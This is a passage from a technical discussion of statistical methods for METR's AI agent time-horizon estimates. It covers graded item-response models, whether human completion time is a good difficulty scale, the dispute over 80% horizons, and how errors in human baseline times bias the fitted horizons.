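Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use the same idea to combine fractional and yes-or-no data in one two-parameter model. Their fractions are the probabilities that AI systems assign to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. They must assume that both kinds of data have the same expected value, which is plausible if a system picks its answers with those probabilities. Even then, *The Masked Advantage* (2026) warns that such a model inherits any miscalibration in the probabilities. The assumption does not hold for partial credit on agents' tasks. The invented agent has a mean score of 0.5 but a success rate of 0.25, and more data would not close that gap.

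### Models for ordered grades

Instead of one threshold or none, an analyst can use several at once. Fumiko Samejima's graded response model, from 1969, divides the scores on question $i$ into grades from 0 to $K$ and gives each grade above 0 its own difficulty:

$$P(X_{ij} \ge k) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_{ik})\big), \qquad b_{i1} < b_{i2} < \dots < b_{iK}$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the grade that pupil $j$ gets. The probability of getting exactly grade $k$ is the probability of reaching $k$ minus the probability of reaching $k+1$. METR's repository experiment has four grades, so it would need three difficulties. With two grades, there is one difficulty and the formula reduces to the two-parameter model.

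In a version for time horizons, each difficulty would be the logarithm of the time $t_{ik}$ that people need to reach grade $k$:

$$P(X_{ij} \ge k) = \sigma\big(\beta_j(\log h_j - \log t_{ik})\big)$$

Suppose people typically reach a score of 0.65 on some task after three hours and 0.90 after eight. A run that scores 0.70 then shows that the agent can do three hours' worth of the task but not eight. The run gets partial credit, and $h_j$ is still a human time at which the agent succeeds half the time. This option preserves the meaning of the 50% horizon better than the other alternatives here. However, METR would have to record when its baseliners first reach each grade, not just how long they take to finish or what they have after eight hours. It could instead estimate the extra difficulties from the agents' results, but those grades would then no longer correspond to human times.

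Geoff Masters's partial credit model, from 1982, looks similar but compares neighbouring grades:

$$\log\frac{P(X_{ij}=k)}{P(X_{ij}=k-1)} = \theta_j - \delta_{ik}$$

The step difficulty $\delta_{ik}$ is the ability at which grades $k$ and $k-1$ are equally likely, not the ability at which a pupil has a 50% chance of reaching grade $k$. If there are three grades and both step difficulties equal the pupil's ability, each grade has a probability of one third, so the pupil has a 67% chance of reaching the middle grade or better and a 33% chance of reaching the top grade. Replacing the step difficulties with human times would therefore not give a 50% horizon directly. One would also have to choose the grade that counts as success, add the probabilities of that grade and all higher grades, and find the human time at which the sum is 50%.

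Graded models have begun to appear in AI evaluation, though for tasks unlike METR's. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies Samejima's model to AI systems that grade text. Text quality replaces the pupil's ability, and differently worded instructions to the judge replace the questions.

### Several thresholds as separate tasks

Liu and colleagues handle partial success more simply on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from machine learning competitions. For each competition, they ask whether the agent made a valid submission, whether it beat the median competitor, and whether it won a medal. They treat each answer as the result of a separate task, which turns their 38 competitions into 114 tasks.

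This works with any program for yes-or-no data, and each threshold gets its own difficulty. But the three results aren't independent, because an agent can't win a medal without a valid submission. The two-parameter model multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent once ability and difficulty are given. An agent that fails to make a valid submission therefore gets three failures for one mistake, and the fit counts them as three separate pieces of evidence. This gives the competitions too much influence and makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

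The 50% horizon can remain valid under this treatment if each threshold has its own human time. Making a valid submission takes a person much less time than winning a medal, so assigning both the time of the whole competition would overstate agents' ability on long tasks. Samejima's model also needs separate times, but it avoids the double counting because it treats the three answers as a single result with four possible grades.

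## Human completion time as the measure of difficulty

METR's fit sets the difficulty of a task equal to the logarithm of its human time. This packs two assumptions into one. The first is that tasks get harder for agents at a constant rate as log human time rises, so that the step from one minute to ten is as large as the step from one hour to ten. The second is that all tasks with the same human time are equally hard. To keep the two apart, write the difficulty of task $i$ as

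$$b_i = f(\log t_i) + u_i$$

Here $f$ gives the average difficulty of tasks with a given human time, and the residual difficulty $u_i$ is how much harder or easier task $i$ is than the average task of its length. METR's fit assumes that $f$ is a straight line and that every $u_i$ is zero, and either assumption can fail without the other.

Kwa and colleagues roughly checked both by regressing each task's average success rate across all agents on log human time. The R² was 0.83, meaning that log human time accounts for 83% of the variation in these success rates. But success rate is only a proxy for difficulty. It can't fall below zero, so it doesn't distinguish a task slightly beyond every agent from one far beyond them.

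### Difficulty learned from the agents' results

BRIDGE, the method of Liu and colleagues, comes closer to a direct test of the straight line because it first estimates task difficulties from successes and failures, without using human times. It does this for METR's 170 original tasks and four other benchmarks of software, machine learning, office work and hacking, then compares the difficulties of METR's tasks with their human times. A straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time fits with an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time.

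The line also predicts human times on tasks that were not used to fit it. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, records how long the first successful team or person took. Liu and colleagues excluded the challenges that no AI system had solved, and BRIDGE's predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded time for 92% of the rest.

They also give a theoretical reason for the straight line. If ability and METR's log horizons both rise at a steady rate with release date, each should be a linear function of the other. Unlike the regression, this argument is nearly circular, because METR computed those horizons by assuming that difficulty is linear in log time.

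METR's tasks take humans from one second to 30 hours. Over so wide a range, a straight line can have a high R² and still miss a bend in the middle or leave a lot of scatter. If the human times were spread evenly on a log scale, an R² of 0.81 would leave an unexplained standard deviation of about 1.5 in natural logarithms, or a factor of more than four in human time.

The straight line is also least secure for the longest tasks, which matter most today, because the data on them are thinnest. Just over half of the possible pairs of system and task had results, but that alone does little harm, because deleting half of the results hardly changed the order of the difficulties (the rank correlation was 0.97). However, only 14 systems had results on METR's tasks, the newest of them Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each contributed one success or failure per task. When all 14 fail a task, the results show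 that it is hard but not how hard, so its estimated difficulty depends on the assumptions built into the fit.

### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian estimate the shape of $f$ instead of assuming it. Their reference model is the logistic curve with a shared slope. Their Model 1 changes one thing, replacing log human time with a function of it:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(\beta(\theta_j - f(\log t_i))\big)$$

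The function $f$, which all agents share, is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that can bend but never falls. Its two ends are fixed because otherwise stretching $f$ and reducing $\beta$ would cancel out. An agent's 50% horizon is the human time at which $f$ equals that agent's ability $\theta_j$.

Model 2, Nguyen and Fithian's explanatory model, adds residual difficulty in two random parts, one shared by the task's family and one specific to the task. The typical size of both parts can change with human completion time. The model also allows for correlation between an agent's runs on the same task. To get an agent's success curve, they average its success probability over the difficulties that a new task of a given length might have.

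The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for agents than one that takes two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's plot shows the two as equal steps.

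They tested the models with the same 12 scores and five-way split of task families they had used to compare shared and separate slopes. Both models beat the reference model on all 12 scores. For most individual agents the difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the two models comes from the pooled results.

Most of the gain comes from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly systems of the GPT-4 generation. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest agents, the three fitted curves nearly coincide, so the correction changes the latest points on METR's plot much less than those in the middle.

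Horizons in the flat stretch are also harder to estimate precisely. Suppose that $f$ rises a third as fast there as elsewhere. An improvement in ability that would raise one agent's horizon from one hour to two would then raise the horizon of an agent in the flat stretch from 3 minutes to 24. An error of the same size in estimated ability would change their estimated horizons by the same factors.

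The flat stretch starts near the border between METR's two main suites, SWAA and HCAST, where success rates drop abruptly. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded in 98% of its runs on SWAA and 30% on HCAST, while GPT-3.5 succeeded in 95% on SWAA and 1% on HCAST. HCAST tasks are longer, which explains much of the difference between the suites but not the abrupt drop at the border.

The way METR timed people doesn't explain the jump. METR didn't count time spent reading general instructions for SWAA, whereas on HCAST tasks of 5 to 15 minutes people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. A short HCAST task therefore involves less real work than its human time suggests, which should make it easier for agents and the jump smaller.

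A more likely cause is that HCAST tasks require an agent to operate a computer, which early systems did badly. Operating a computer is about as hard in a 2-minute task as in a 30-minute one, so it could produce both the jump and the flat stretch after it. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the bend comes from METR's mix of tasks, and another suite might not have it.

### Is the bend in the scale or in the curve?

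An agent's success curve depends on both the difficulty scale $f$ and the link function, which turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability. METR uses the logistic function as its link. With a single agent, one can reproduce any falling curve exactly by keeping the logistic link and choosing a suitable $f$, or by keeping $f$ straight and choosing a different link. One agent's results therefore can't show whether a bend in its curve comes from $f$ or from the link.

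Comparing agents of different ability can show whether a flat stretch in the success curve comes from the link or from the scale. A flat stretch in the link would appear at the same success rate for every agent, and a flat stretch in the scale would appear at the same human time. Suppose one agent has a horizon of 5 minutes and another has a horizon of 5 hours. If the link is flat around 50%, the first agent's curve levels off near 5 minutes and the second's near 5 hours. If the scale is flat from 2 to 30 minutes, both curves level off in that range, though the second agent's curve hardly changes because it already succeeds at nearly all tasks of that length.

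Nguyen and Fithian's results fit the second pattern. The six agents they single out for their bent curves can't distinguish the two explanations on their own, because all six have horizons between 2 and 15 minutes and both explanations predict much the same curves for them. The stronger agents are more informative, because the straight-line fit shows no comparable error near their horizons. The bend could still be peculiar to GPT-4-era systems, since newer agents pass too many of these short tasks to show whether the 30-minute ones are any harder for them.

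This also explains why an earlier attempt with splines did not improve predictions. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) wrote that a monotone spline would be better than the plain logistic curve for horizons at other success rates, but that its suite had too few tasks for more than a couple of extra parameters. In the March note, Barry then fitted a separate monotone spline for each agent, which predicted held-out results no better than the logistic curve. With separate splines, the bend has to be estimated from each agent's runs alone, while a shared spline needs only a few extra parameters for all 26 systems together.

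### Horizon or ability?

Model 2 gives each agent a horizon and an ability, which Nguyen and Fithian call its Rasch ability. They fitted a straight line relating these abilities to the logarithms of METR's horizons, and it fit almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons agree better with Model 2's abilities than with Model 2's horizons.

Part of the reason is that a shared-slope fit matches each agent's average predicted success rate to its actual one. So if all agents attempt the same tasks, an agent's estimated ability depends only on its weighted average success rate, not on which tasks it passed. The same is true of an ordinary Rasch model. Two such models must rank the agents identically and can differ only in the spacing between them. METR's headline fit and Model 2 both depart slightly from this.

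The spacing also agrees, which wasn't guaranteed. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the flat stretch covers only a small part of the suite, while every task contributes to the ability estimate. A straight line is close enough to $f$ over the whole suite to give nearly the right abilities. The error arises when METR converts an ability into minutes. If $f$ is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, an agent that METR places at 5 minutes doesn't necessarily succeed at half of all 5-minute tasks, though its position relative to other agents is about right.

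So the steady climb on METR's plot is well supported as a climb in ability. Calling it a steady doubling of task length also requires $f$ to be straight, which it seems to be from 30 minutes up to the longest tasks in the suite. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* suggested that horizons might add little information beyond benchmark accuracy, which is nearly right for comparing agents on a fixed set of tasks. The human times add a unit of measurement, which is why people outside the field pay attention to the plot.

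### Tasks of the same length

Even if $f$ were perfectly straight, the model would still need the second assumption, and the evidence against that one is stronger. Kwa and colleagues computed each agent's excess success rate on each task, the relative difference between its actual success rate and the rate its fitted curve predicts. If human time captured everything about a task's difficulty for agents, these excess rates would be uncorrelated between agents. Their average correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.71 for the raw success rates, so some tasks are harder for agents in general than their length suggests.

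The "messiness" of tasks may explain some of the variation in success that human time does not. Raters checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as having no way to check an answer or having to coordinate several things in real time. On HCAST, each additional kind was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower relative to what human time predicts, and messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation in the gap between actual and predicted success. Kwa and colleagues warn that they picked these properties partly because they expected agents to struggle with them, so the relationship may be weaker for other generations of agents.

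A change that makes a task slower for people can make it easier for an AI agent. One task is to find a fact in "the AR report", which is somewhere in a set of folders. Kwa and colleagues made a second version with meaningless file and folder names and a prompt that no longer named the report. Human completion time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the ARA report, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly. On METR's scale, the second version counts as harder because it takes people more than twice as long.

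Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty for AI outside METR's suite. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) measured how much text AI systems generate per correct answer on a set of mathematical programming problems. Among the problems GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time, the times of the fastest human solvers explained 54% of the variation in this measure on a log scale.

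In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated how much the difficulty of METR's tasks varies after accounting for human completion time. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations the factor is about 22, so a one-hour task can be about as hard as an average task that takes nearly three working days.

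### Typical and marginal horizons

Residual difficulty gives "the 80% horizon" two possible meanings. To see this, let $f$ be a straight line, give all tasks the same slope $\beta$, and measure residual difficulty in units of log time, with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. An agent with a 50% horizon of $h$ then succeeds at a task with probability

$$P = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t - u)\big)$$

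The typical 80% horizon is the human time at which the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. Setting $u = 0$ gives the usual formula, $h / 4^{1/\beta}$. The marginal 80% horizon is the human time at which the agent's average success rate over all tasks of that length is 80%.

Suppose $h$ is 60 minutes and both $\beta$ and $s$ are 1.5. The typical 80% horizon is $60/4^{1/1.5}$, or about 24 minutes. But not every 24-minute task is typical:

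| Tasks that take people 24 minutes | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation easier than average | 97% |
| Average difficulty | 80% |
| One standard deviation harder than average | 30% |
| All tasks of this length together | 69% |

Easier tasks can raise the success rate above 80% by at most 20 points, while harder ones can lower it by up to 80. The average is therefore below 80%, and the agent averages 80% only on shorter tasks. At 50%, the rate can rise or fall by up to 50 points, so the gains and losses cancel and the two horizons are the same.

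The average over $u$ has no exact formula, but a standard approximation treats the marginal curve as another logistic curve with a shallower slope:

$$\beta' \approx \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1 + \beta^2 s^2/2.9}}$$

In the example, $\beta'$ is about 0.90, and the marginal 80% horizon is $60/4^{1/0.90}$, or about 13 minutes. Computing the average numerically gives about 12 minutes. An agent's curve can therefore be steep on tasks of equal difficulty but much shallower when plotted against human time.

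Such a mixture would produce shallow slopes like those METR obtained in 2025. BRIDGE allows a rough comparison because Liu and colleagues plot success against times computed from the learned difficulties, which removes the residual difficulty and makes their 80% horizons typical ones. For the best systems, these were about a third of the 50% horizons, whereas METR's were a fourth to a sixth. This difference is in the expected direction, though the methods also differ in other ways.

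### The dispute over 80% horizons

In February 2026 Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Moss took them to be typical horizons, because METR's fit leaves out residual difficulty. Moss's own model put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical 80% horizon at 21 minutes and its marginal one at 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. The marginal horizon is the relevant one for predicting whether an agent will complete a task of a given length, and Barry agreed with Moss on this.

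Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's 2025 paper, replied that the fit is closer to the marginal kind. METR fits the logistic curve near one hour to all runs on tasks of about that length, including unusually easy and unusually hard tasks. It can't compute a typical horizon because it never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. Barry agreed, since residual difficulty already shapes METR's fitted curve.

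Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's horizons typical, but doubted that a curve could capture the marginal success rate without explicitly averaging over the residual difficulties. Barry accepted that METR's fit only approximates that rate.

That approximation can be good, as the worked example shows. A logistic curve fitted to a large number of the agent's results without $u$ would have a slope of about 0.90 instead of 1.5. The lower slope largely makes up for the missing term, so the 80% horizon would be about 13 minutes, close to the true marginal value of 12.

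Results on real data are similar. Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2 does the explicit averaging that Moss asked for, and the shared-slope logistic model does no averaging, yet their success curves nearly coincide for the strongest agents. The curves would be far apart if ignoring residual difficulty inflated 80% horizons tenfold.

The concession was about what METR's horizons mean and didn't bring the estimates any closer, so Moss's numbers still need explaining. For the newest agent in Moss's plot, Kwa compared a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of 5 minutes with METR's 42 minutes. If METR's figure is an estimate of the marginal horizon, the two estimates of that horizon, 5 and 42 minutes, differ by a factor of about eight.

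Residual difficulty alone can't produce such a low figure. If all tasks shared one slope, a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 4.7 would separate the typical and marginal 80% horizons by at most a factor of 3.7, however steep the slope. In Moss's results, they differ by a factor of more than 20. The rest of the gap probably comes from Moss's model giving each task its own slope. A task with a slope near zero gives every agent about a 50% chance of success, so a fair number of such tasks would keep the average below 80% until the human time was very short. It is doubtful that agents fail that often on short tasks, given that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed practically all the SWAA questions.

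Barry had built a Bayesian model of the same data that also averages over residual difficulty. It gave the opposite result, with 80% horizons for the leading agents about twice as long as METR's. Barry attributed some of this difference to task selection, since the 50% horizons were often longer too. Most of the differences were within the margin of error.

After a quick look at Moss's code, Barry suggested that the disagreement arose because Moss used a single spread for all tasks, whether their human times came from timed attempts or from an expert's estimate. An estimate that is off by a factor of three makes a task look three times too hard or too easy for its length, and Moss's model counts that error as residual difficulty. Barry treated the two groups separately and defined the horizon only for tasks with measured times. Which treatment is right depends on the use. Someone who has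 only guessed how long a job would take a person should expect the wider spread, and therefore the shorter 80% horizon.

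## Errors in the human times

Barry is unusual in treating timed and estimated tasks separately. METR's fit treats every human time as exact, whether it comes from several timed attempts or an expert's estimate. A wrong time puts the agents' results on that task in the wrong place on the horizontal axis.

### Few baselines and many estimates

Most human times are based on very few attempts. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number at about four per task, not all of them successful. Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, counts two or three successful baselines for a typical HCAST task. People differ a lot in speed, so the mean of two or three times can be far from the mean for a larger group.

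In the March note for METR, Barry estimated how far baseline times are from a task's true time. Barry assumed that each successful baseline equals the true time multiplied by a random factor, with the same spread for all tasks, and inferred that spread from tasks with several successful baselines. By this estimate, about 80% of single baselines are within a factor of three of the true time. If three baselines are combined by taking their geometric mean, the same spread implies that about 80% of the means are within a factor of about 1.8.

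Expert estimates are less accurate. METR's researchers base them on evidence such as the times of similar tasks and trial runs that didn't follow the baseline rules. Estimates make up 29% of the human times in TH1.1, but 26 of the 31 that are eight hours or more. For some tasks that METR had estimated and people later completed in baselines, Barry compared the two times and found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. At that accuracy, a task estimated at 16 hours could easily take people four hours, or 60. The errors may be larger in the estimates METR relies on, because those are for tasks without a successful baseline, which this comparison leaves out.

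### Times from successful attempts only

METR computes a task's human time from successful baselines only. Kwa and colleagues explain that estimating how success depends on time for each task would take far more baselines. They also wanted to exclude failures that have no counterpart in agents, such as those of people who lacked the expertise for their task or gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom. The payment scheme encouraged giving up, because contractors could often expect to earn more by making a quick guess or quitting and moving on to another task.

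Ignoring failed attempts makes the recorded times too short. Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR would record 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. If the third person would have needed at least eight hours, the geometric mean of all three times would be at least four hours.

Survival analysis, a set of methods for data in which some durations are only lower limits, would use the third attempt in this way. According to METR's January note, this would lengthen the measured times. Survival analysis usually assumes that people who give up would have needed about as long as those still working at that point. METR's payment scheme makes this doubtful, because people had the most reason to quit when they expected a task to take them a long time.

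The bias is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. An agent that completes such a task gets credit for less human time than it should, so its estimated horizon is too short. The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes this argument, but the human-relative horizon it proposes reuses METR's times and so has the same bias. Kwa and colleagues accept that the bias exists and that it may make improvement look somewhat slower than it is. For the newest agents the effect is mostly indirect, since few of the longest tasks have baselines.

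### The time horizon of the baseliners

Kwa and colleagues also fitted a success curve to the baseliners' own attempts. If people failed only because they ran out of time, their horizon should roughly equal their time limit, because an eight-hour task is one that about half of people finish within eight hours. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours, but their horizon was around 1.5 hours.

Kwa and colleagues consider the baseliners' 1.5-hour horizon artificially low, again because so many failures seemed to result from the payment scheme. If it were accurate, o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, would already have overtaken METR's skilled professionals in 2025. The figure does show how much it matters that human times include only successful attempts. About half of the people who tried tasks with a human time of 1.5 hours failed, so an agent with a 1.5-hour horizon succeeded about as often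 as the baseliners on those tasks.

### Whose time?

Even a perfectly measured time depends on who does the task. In the experiment with issues from METR's own repository, four issues had times from both a maintainer and an outside contractor. The maintainers took 5 to 20 minutes, while the contractors took 69 to 113 minutes, or 5 to 18 times as long on the same issue. One of the contractors' solutions still needed fixes.

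The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One issue asked for simple comments in ten Python files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93. Agents failed it in all of about 30 runs, which would be much less surprising for a 93-minute task than for a five-minute one. The contractors often didn't know the repository's tools, while the agents knew them but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. Four issues with one contractor each are too few to estimate the ratio between contractor and maintainer times precisely, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

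Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would shorten the recorded times rather than lengthen them. METR's January note adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be even faster.

If a different group of people took three times as long on every task, every horizon would triple and the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time changes only if the ratio between the two groups' times varies with task length. Kwa and colleagues found such a case in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. Its annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Kwa and colleagues counted fixes labelled "under 15 minutes" as 3.9 minutes, but when they timed people on four of them, the geometric mean was 33 minutes. Two fixes labelled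 "one to four hours" took between two and three hours, close to the two hours that Kwa and colleagues had assigned to that label.

Underestimating the human times for short tasks shortens the horizons of weak agents. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes, respectively. As a result, horizons on SWE-bench Verified seemed to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for agents from 2024.

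Random errors affect the trend much less. When Kwa and colleagues multiplied the human times by random factors, the trend changed little. In METR's January note, Kwa argues that even errors that vary with task length wouldn't affect the doubling time much, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. He also relays a caveat from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if it consistently over- or underestimates the human times for the longer tasks, most of which have no baselines.

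### What random error does to the curve

Because of random errors in the human times, the tasks with the longest recorded times are, on average, shorter than recorded. They include some shorter tasks that METR overestimated, but few longer tasks that it underestimated, because there are few longer tasks. The reverse is true of the tasks with the shortest recorded times.

Agents therefore do better on tasks recorded as long than they would on tasks that really are that long, and worse on tasks recorded as short. This makes the fitted curve flatter than the true one, an effect statisticians call attenuation.

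To see what it does to horizons, suppose that the true log times have a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and that METR records $w_i = \log t_i + e_i$. The error $e_i$ is independent of the true time and has standard deviation $\sigma_e$. Tasks recorded at $w$ then have an average true log time of

$$\mu + \lambda(w-\mu), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

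The agent's success rate is 50% where this average equals $\log h$. The recorded horizon $h^*$ therefore satisfies

$$\log h^* = \mu + \frac{\log h - \mu}{\lambda}$$

Because $\lambda$ is less than 1, the error pushes horizons away from the middle of the task range. It also flattens the curve further, as residual difficulty does, because tasks with the same recorded time have different true times.

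For illustration, let the middle of the range be 30 minutes, $\tau$ be 1.5 and $\sigma_e$ be 0.75, so that $\lambda$ is 0.8. For agents with a true slope of 1, the two effects together give:

| True 50% horizon | Recorded 50% horizon | True 80% horizon | Recorded 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 30 min | 7.5 min | 4.7 min |
| 2 h | 2 h 50 min | 30 min | 26 min |
| 8 h | 16 h | 2 h | 2 h 29 min |

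The strongest agent's 50% horizon doubles, and the other two agents' 80% horizons fall. The strongest agent's 80% horizon rises because that horizon is well above the middle of the range. The effect is weaker for METR's tasks because they are spread more widely than these invented ones. Barry expects the same general pattern in METR's data, with 50% horizons too long for the most capable agents and 80% horizons mostly too short.

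### Classical and Berkson error

The discussion so far has assumed classical error, in which the recorded time is the true time plus independent noise. In Berkson error, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in 1950, the true time varies around the recorded time. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) works out the consequences of both types of error for data like METR's.

Under Berkson error, tasks recorded at eight hours take eight hours on average (in log time), so the errors add scatter but don't push the horizons outwards. With errors of the same size as in the table, the strongest agent's 50% horizon would stay at eight hours, and its 80% horizon would fall from two hours to about 1 hour 45 minutes.

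The error in timed baselines resembles classical error, because each baseline is a noisy measurement of how long the task typically takes. The error from assigning eight hours to every RE-Bench task resembles Berkson error, if eight hours is right on average. Expert estimates probably contain both kinds. An estimate from a single trial run has classical error, while the error in one copied from similar tasks is closer to Berkson, because the true times vary around the group's typical time.

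The tasks with both an estimate and baselines could help to show whether the error is Berkson or classical. In a regression of the log of the baseline time on the log of the estimate, pure Berkson error should give a slope of 1 and classical error a slope below 1. Barry reports the size of the errors but not this slope.

### The eight-hour cap

Barry tested in two ways how much the errors matter. The simpler one lowers every human time above eight hours to eight. Barry thought there was good reason to believe that several tasks really take at least eight hours, so the cap should remove the worst overestimates without being too severe. The cap can't correct smaller errors, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours.

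The cap reduced the 50% horizons of recent agents by 10–15% and had less effect on older agents and on 80% horizons. Reducing the longest task times would lower the horizons somewhat even if all the times were right. Some agents still had horizons above eight hours, so wildly overestimated times for a few tasks can't be the main reason for the long horizons.

### SIMEX

Barry's other method was SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. Nobody can take the noise out of the recorded times, but it is easy to add more and see how the horizons respond. Barry's version works as follows:

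1. Decide how noisy the times already are. Barry gave the log of a time based on $n$ baselines a standard deviation of $0.78/\sqrt{n}$, and the log of an estimate 1.05. SWAA times got no noise.
2. Choose a level $\zeta$ and add random noise with $\zeta$ times the existing variance. The total variance is now $1+\zeta$ times what it was.
3. Refit the success curve. Barry did this for 200 noisy copies of the data at each level.
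4. Fit a curve $h(\zeta) = h(0)\,e^{b\zeta}$ to the resulting horizons, where $h(0)$ is the horizon from the original data.
5. Extend the curve back to $\zeta = -1$, where the total noise would be zero. The corrected horizon is $h(0)\,e^{-b}$.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the SIMEX correction lowers the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. On the fitted curve, doubling the noise variance lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 1.57, and SIMEX divides the original horizon by that factor.

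Doubling the noise increased the horizon by between 0% and 150% across the individual noisy copies. Reversing these increases gives a downward correction of between 0% and 60%, the same range that Barry could not rule out. For agents before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction makes little difference to the 50% horizon. It generally raises 80% horizons, though by only 9% for Opus 4.6.

The correction changes the shared-slope fit much less, lowering its 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, probably because the other agents' results keep the slope from flattening. The two fits nearly agree after correction, although they differed by more than three and a half hours before. This agreement is another reason to prefer the shared slope, but it doesn't confirm the corrected value, because both corrections assume the same amount and kind of noise.

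The kind of error matters because SIMEX adds classical error. Zhao shows that when the existing error is Berkson, adding classical error still changes the estimates, so SIMEX corrects for a bias that doesn't exist. Zhao's proof concerns a quantity computed from repeated runs, but the same logic applies to horizons. If the errors in the estimates for long tasks are mostly Berkson, then the 36% correction is too large. We can't tell which kind of error is present from how the results change when error is added.

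The correction also leaves out the bias from ignoring failed baselines, which works in the opposite direction. Nobody has measured the two together, so it isn't certain that errors in the human times make the newest horizons too long overall.

### A full model of the human times

A fuller approach would treat each task's true time $t_i$ as unknown and estimate it along with everything else. If $y_{ik}$ is the time of baseline $k$ on task $i$ and $g_i$ is an expert's estimate, a simple version would be

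$$\log y_{ik} = \log t_i + e_{ik}, \qquad \log g_i = a + \log t_i + d_i$$

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h_j - \log t_i - u_i)\big)$$

Here $e_{ik}$ and $d_i$ are random errors, $a$ is the average bias of the estimates, and $u_i$ is the residual difficulty. Failed baselines could enter as lower limits on $y_{ik}$, at least where the person was still seriously trying.

Errors in the times are hard to separate from residual difficulty. If every agent fails a task recorded as one hour, the task may take people longer than an hour, or it may be unusually hard for agents. Several baselines on the same task would show how uncertain its time is, but METR's public data contain only their geometric mean. Moss therefore treated the human times as known and warned that the resulting intervals were too narrow. In the comments, Moss added that a model of the times based on the public data alone would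 depend mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

METR's private data would help with the timed tasks. For the 26 long tasks that have only an estimated human time, the model would still have to assume errors of the size found in other, mostly shorter tasks.

In March, Barry hoped to build a Bayesian model that accounts for this noise directly, but the reanalyses from the autumn of 2026 don't include one. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are well measured, while Zhao uses Barry's noise estimates and SIMEX as a sensitivity check.

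## Whether one ability number is enough

More accurate human completion times would improve only the difficulty term in METR's model. The model would still give each agent a single ability, the logarithm of its horizon, whether the task is to break a cipher or to speed up a program.

A test is unidimensional if one number per agent accounts for all the association between outcomes on different tasks. Agents that pass a hard debugging task also tend to pass a hard cipher task, because strong agents do well on both. Among agents of equal ability, however, a pass on one task should carry no information about the other. If $Y_{ij}$ is 1 when agent $j$ succeeds at task $i$ and 0 when it fails, the condition for $I$ tasks is

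$$P(Y_{1j}=y_1,\dots,Y_{Ij}=y_I\mid\theta_j)=\prod_{i=1}^{I}P(Y_{ij}=y_i\mid\theta_j)$$

The chance of success on each task must also never fall as $\theta_j$ rises. Without this second requirement, any set of results would satisfy the definition, because $\theta_j$ could be a code number for the agent's whole list of results.

METR's headline fit also gives each agent a slope. But the slope only describes how success falls as human completion time increases, so it can't represent an agent being better at debugging than at ciphers.

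### Two agents with opposite strengths

Suppose that half the tasks of every length are debugging and half are optimization (making a program faster). Agent C has a horizon of four hours on debugging and 15 minutes on optimization. Agent D has the reverse, and all slopes are 1. On one-hour tasks, C succeeds at 80% of the debugging and 20% of the optimization, or 50% overall. D also succeeds at 50%, so both agents have a one-hour horizon, although C is four times as likely as D to fix a one-hour bug.

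C and D no longer have the same horizon once the mix of tasks changes. If optimization makes up 80% of the tasks at every length, C's horizon falls to 23 minutes and D's rises to 2 hours 38 minutes.

The mix can also change with task length. Suppose that 80% of the tasks of up to an hour are debugging, and 80% of the longer ones are optimization:

| Human time | C's success rate | D's success rate |
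|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 59% |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 44% |
| 2 hours | 22% | 56% |
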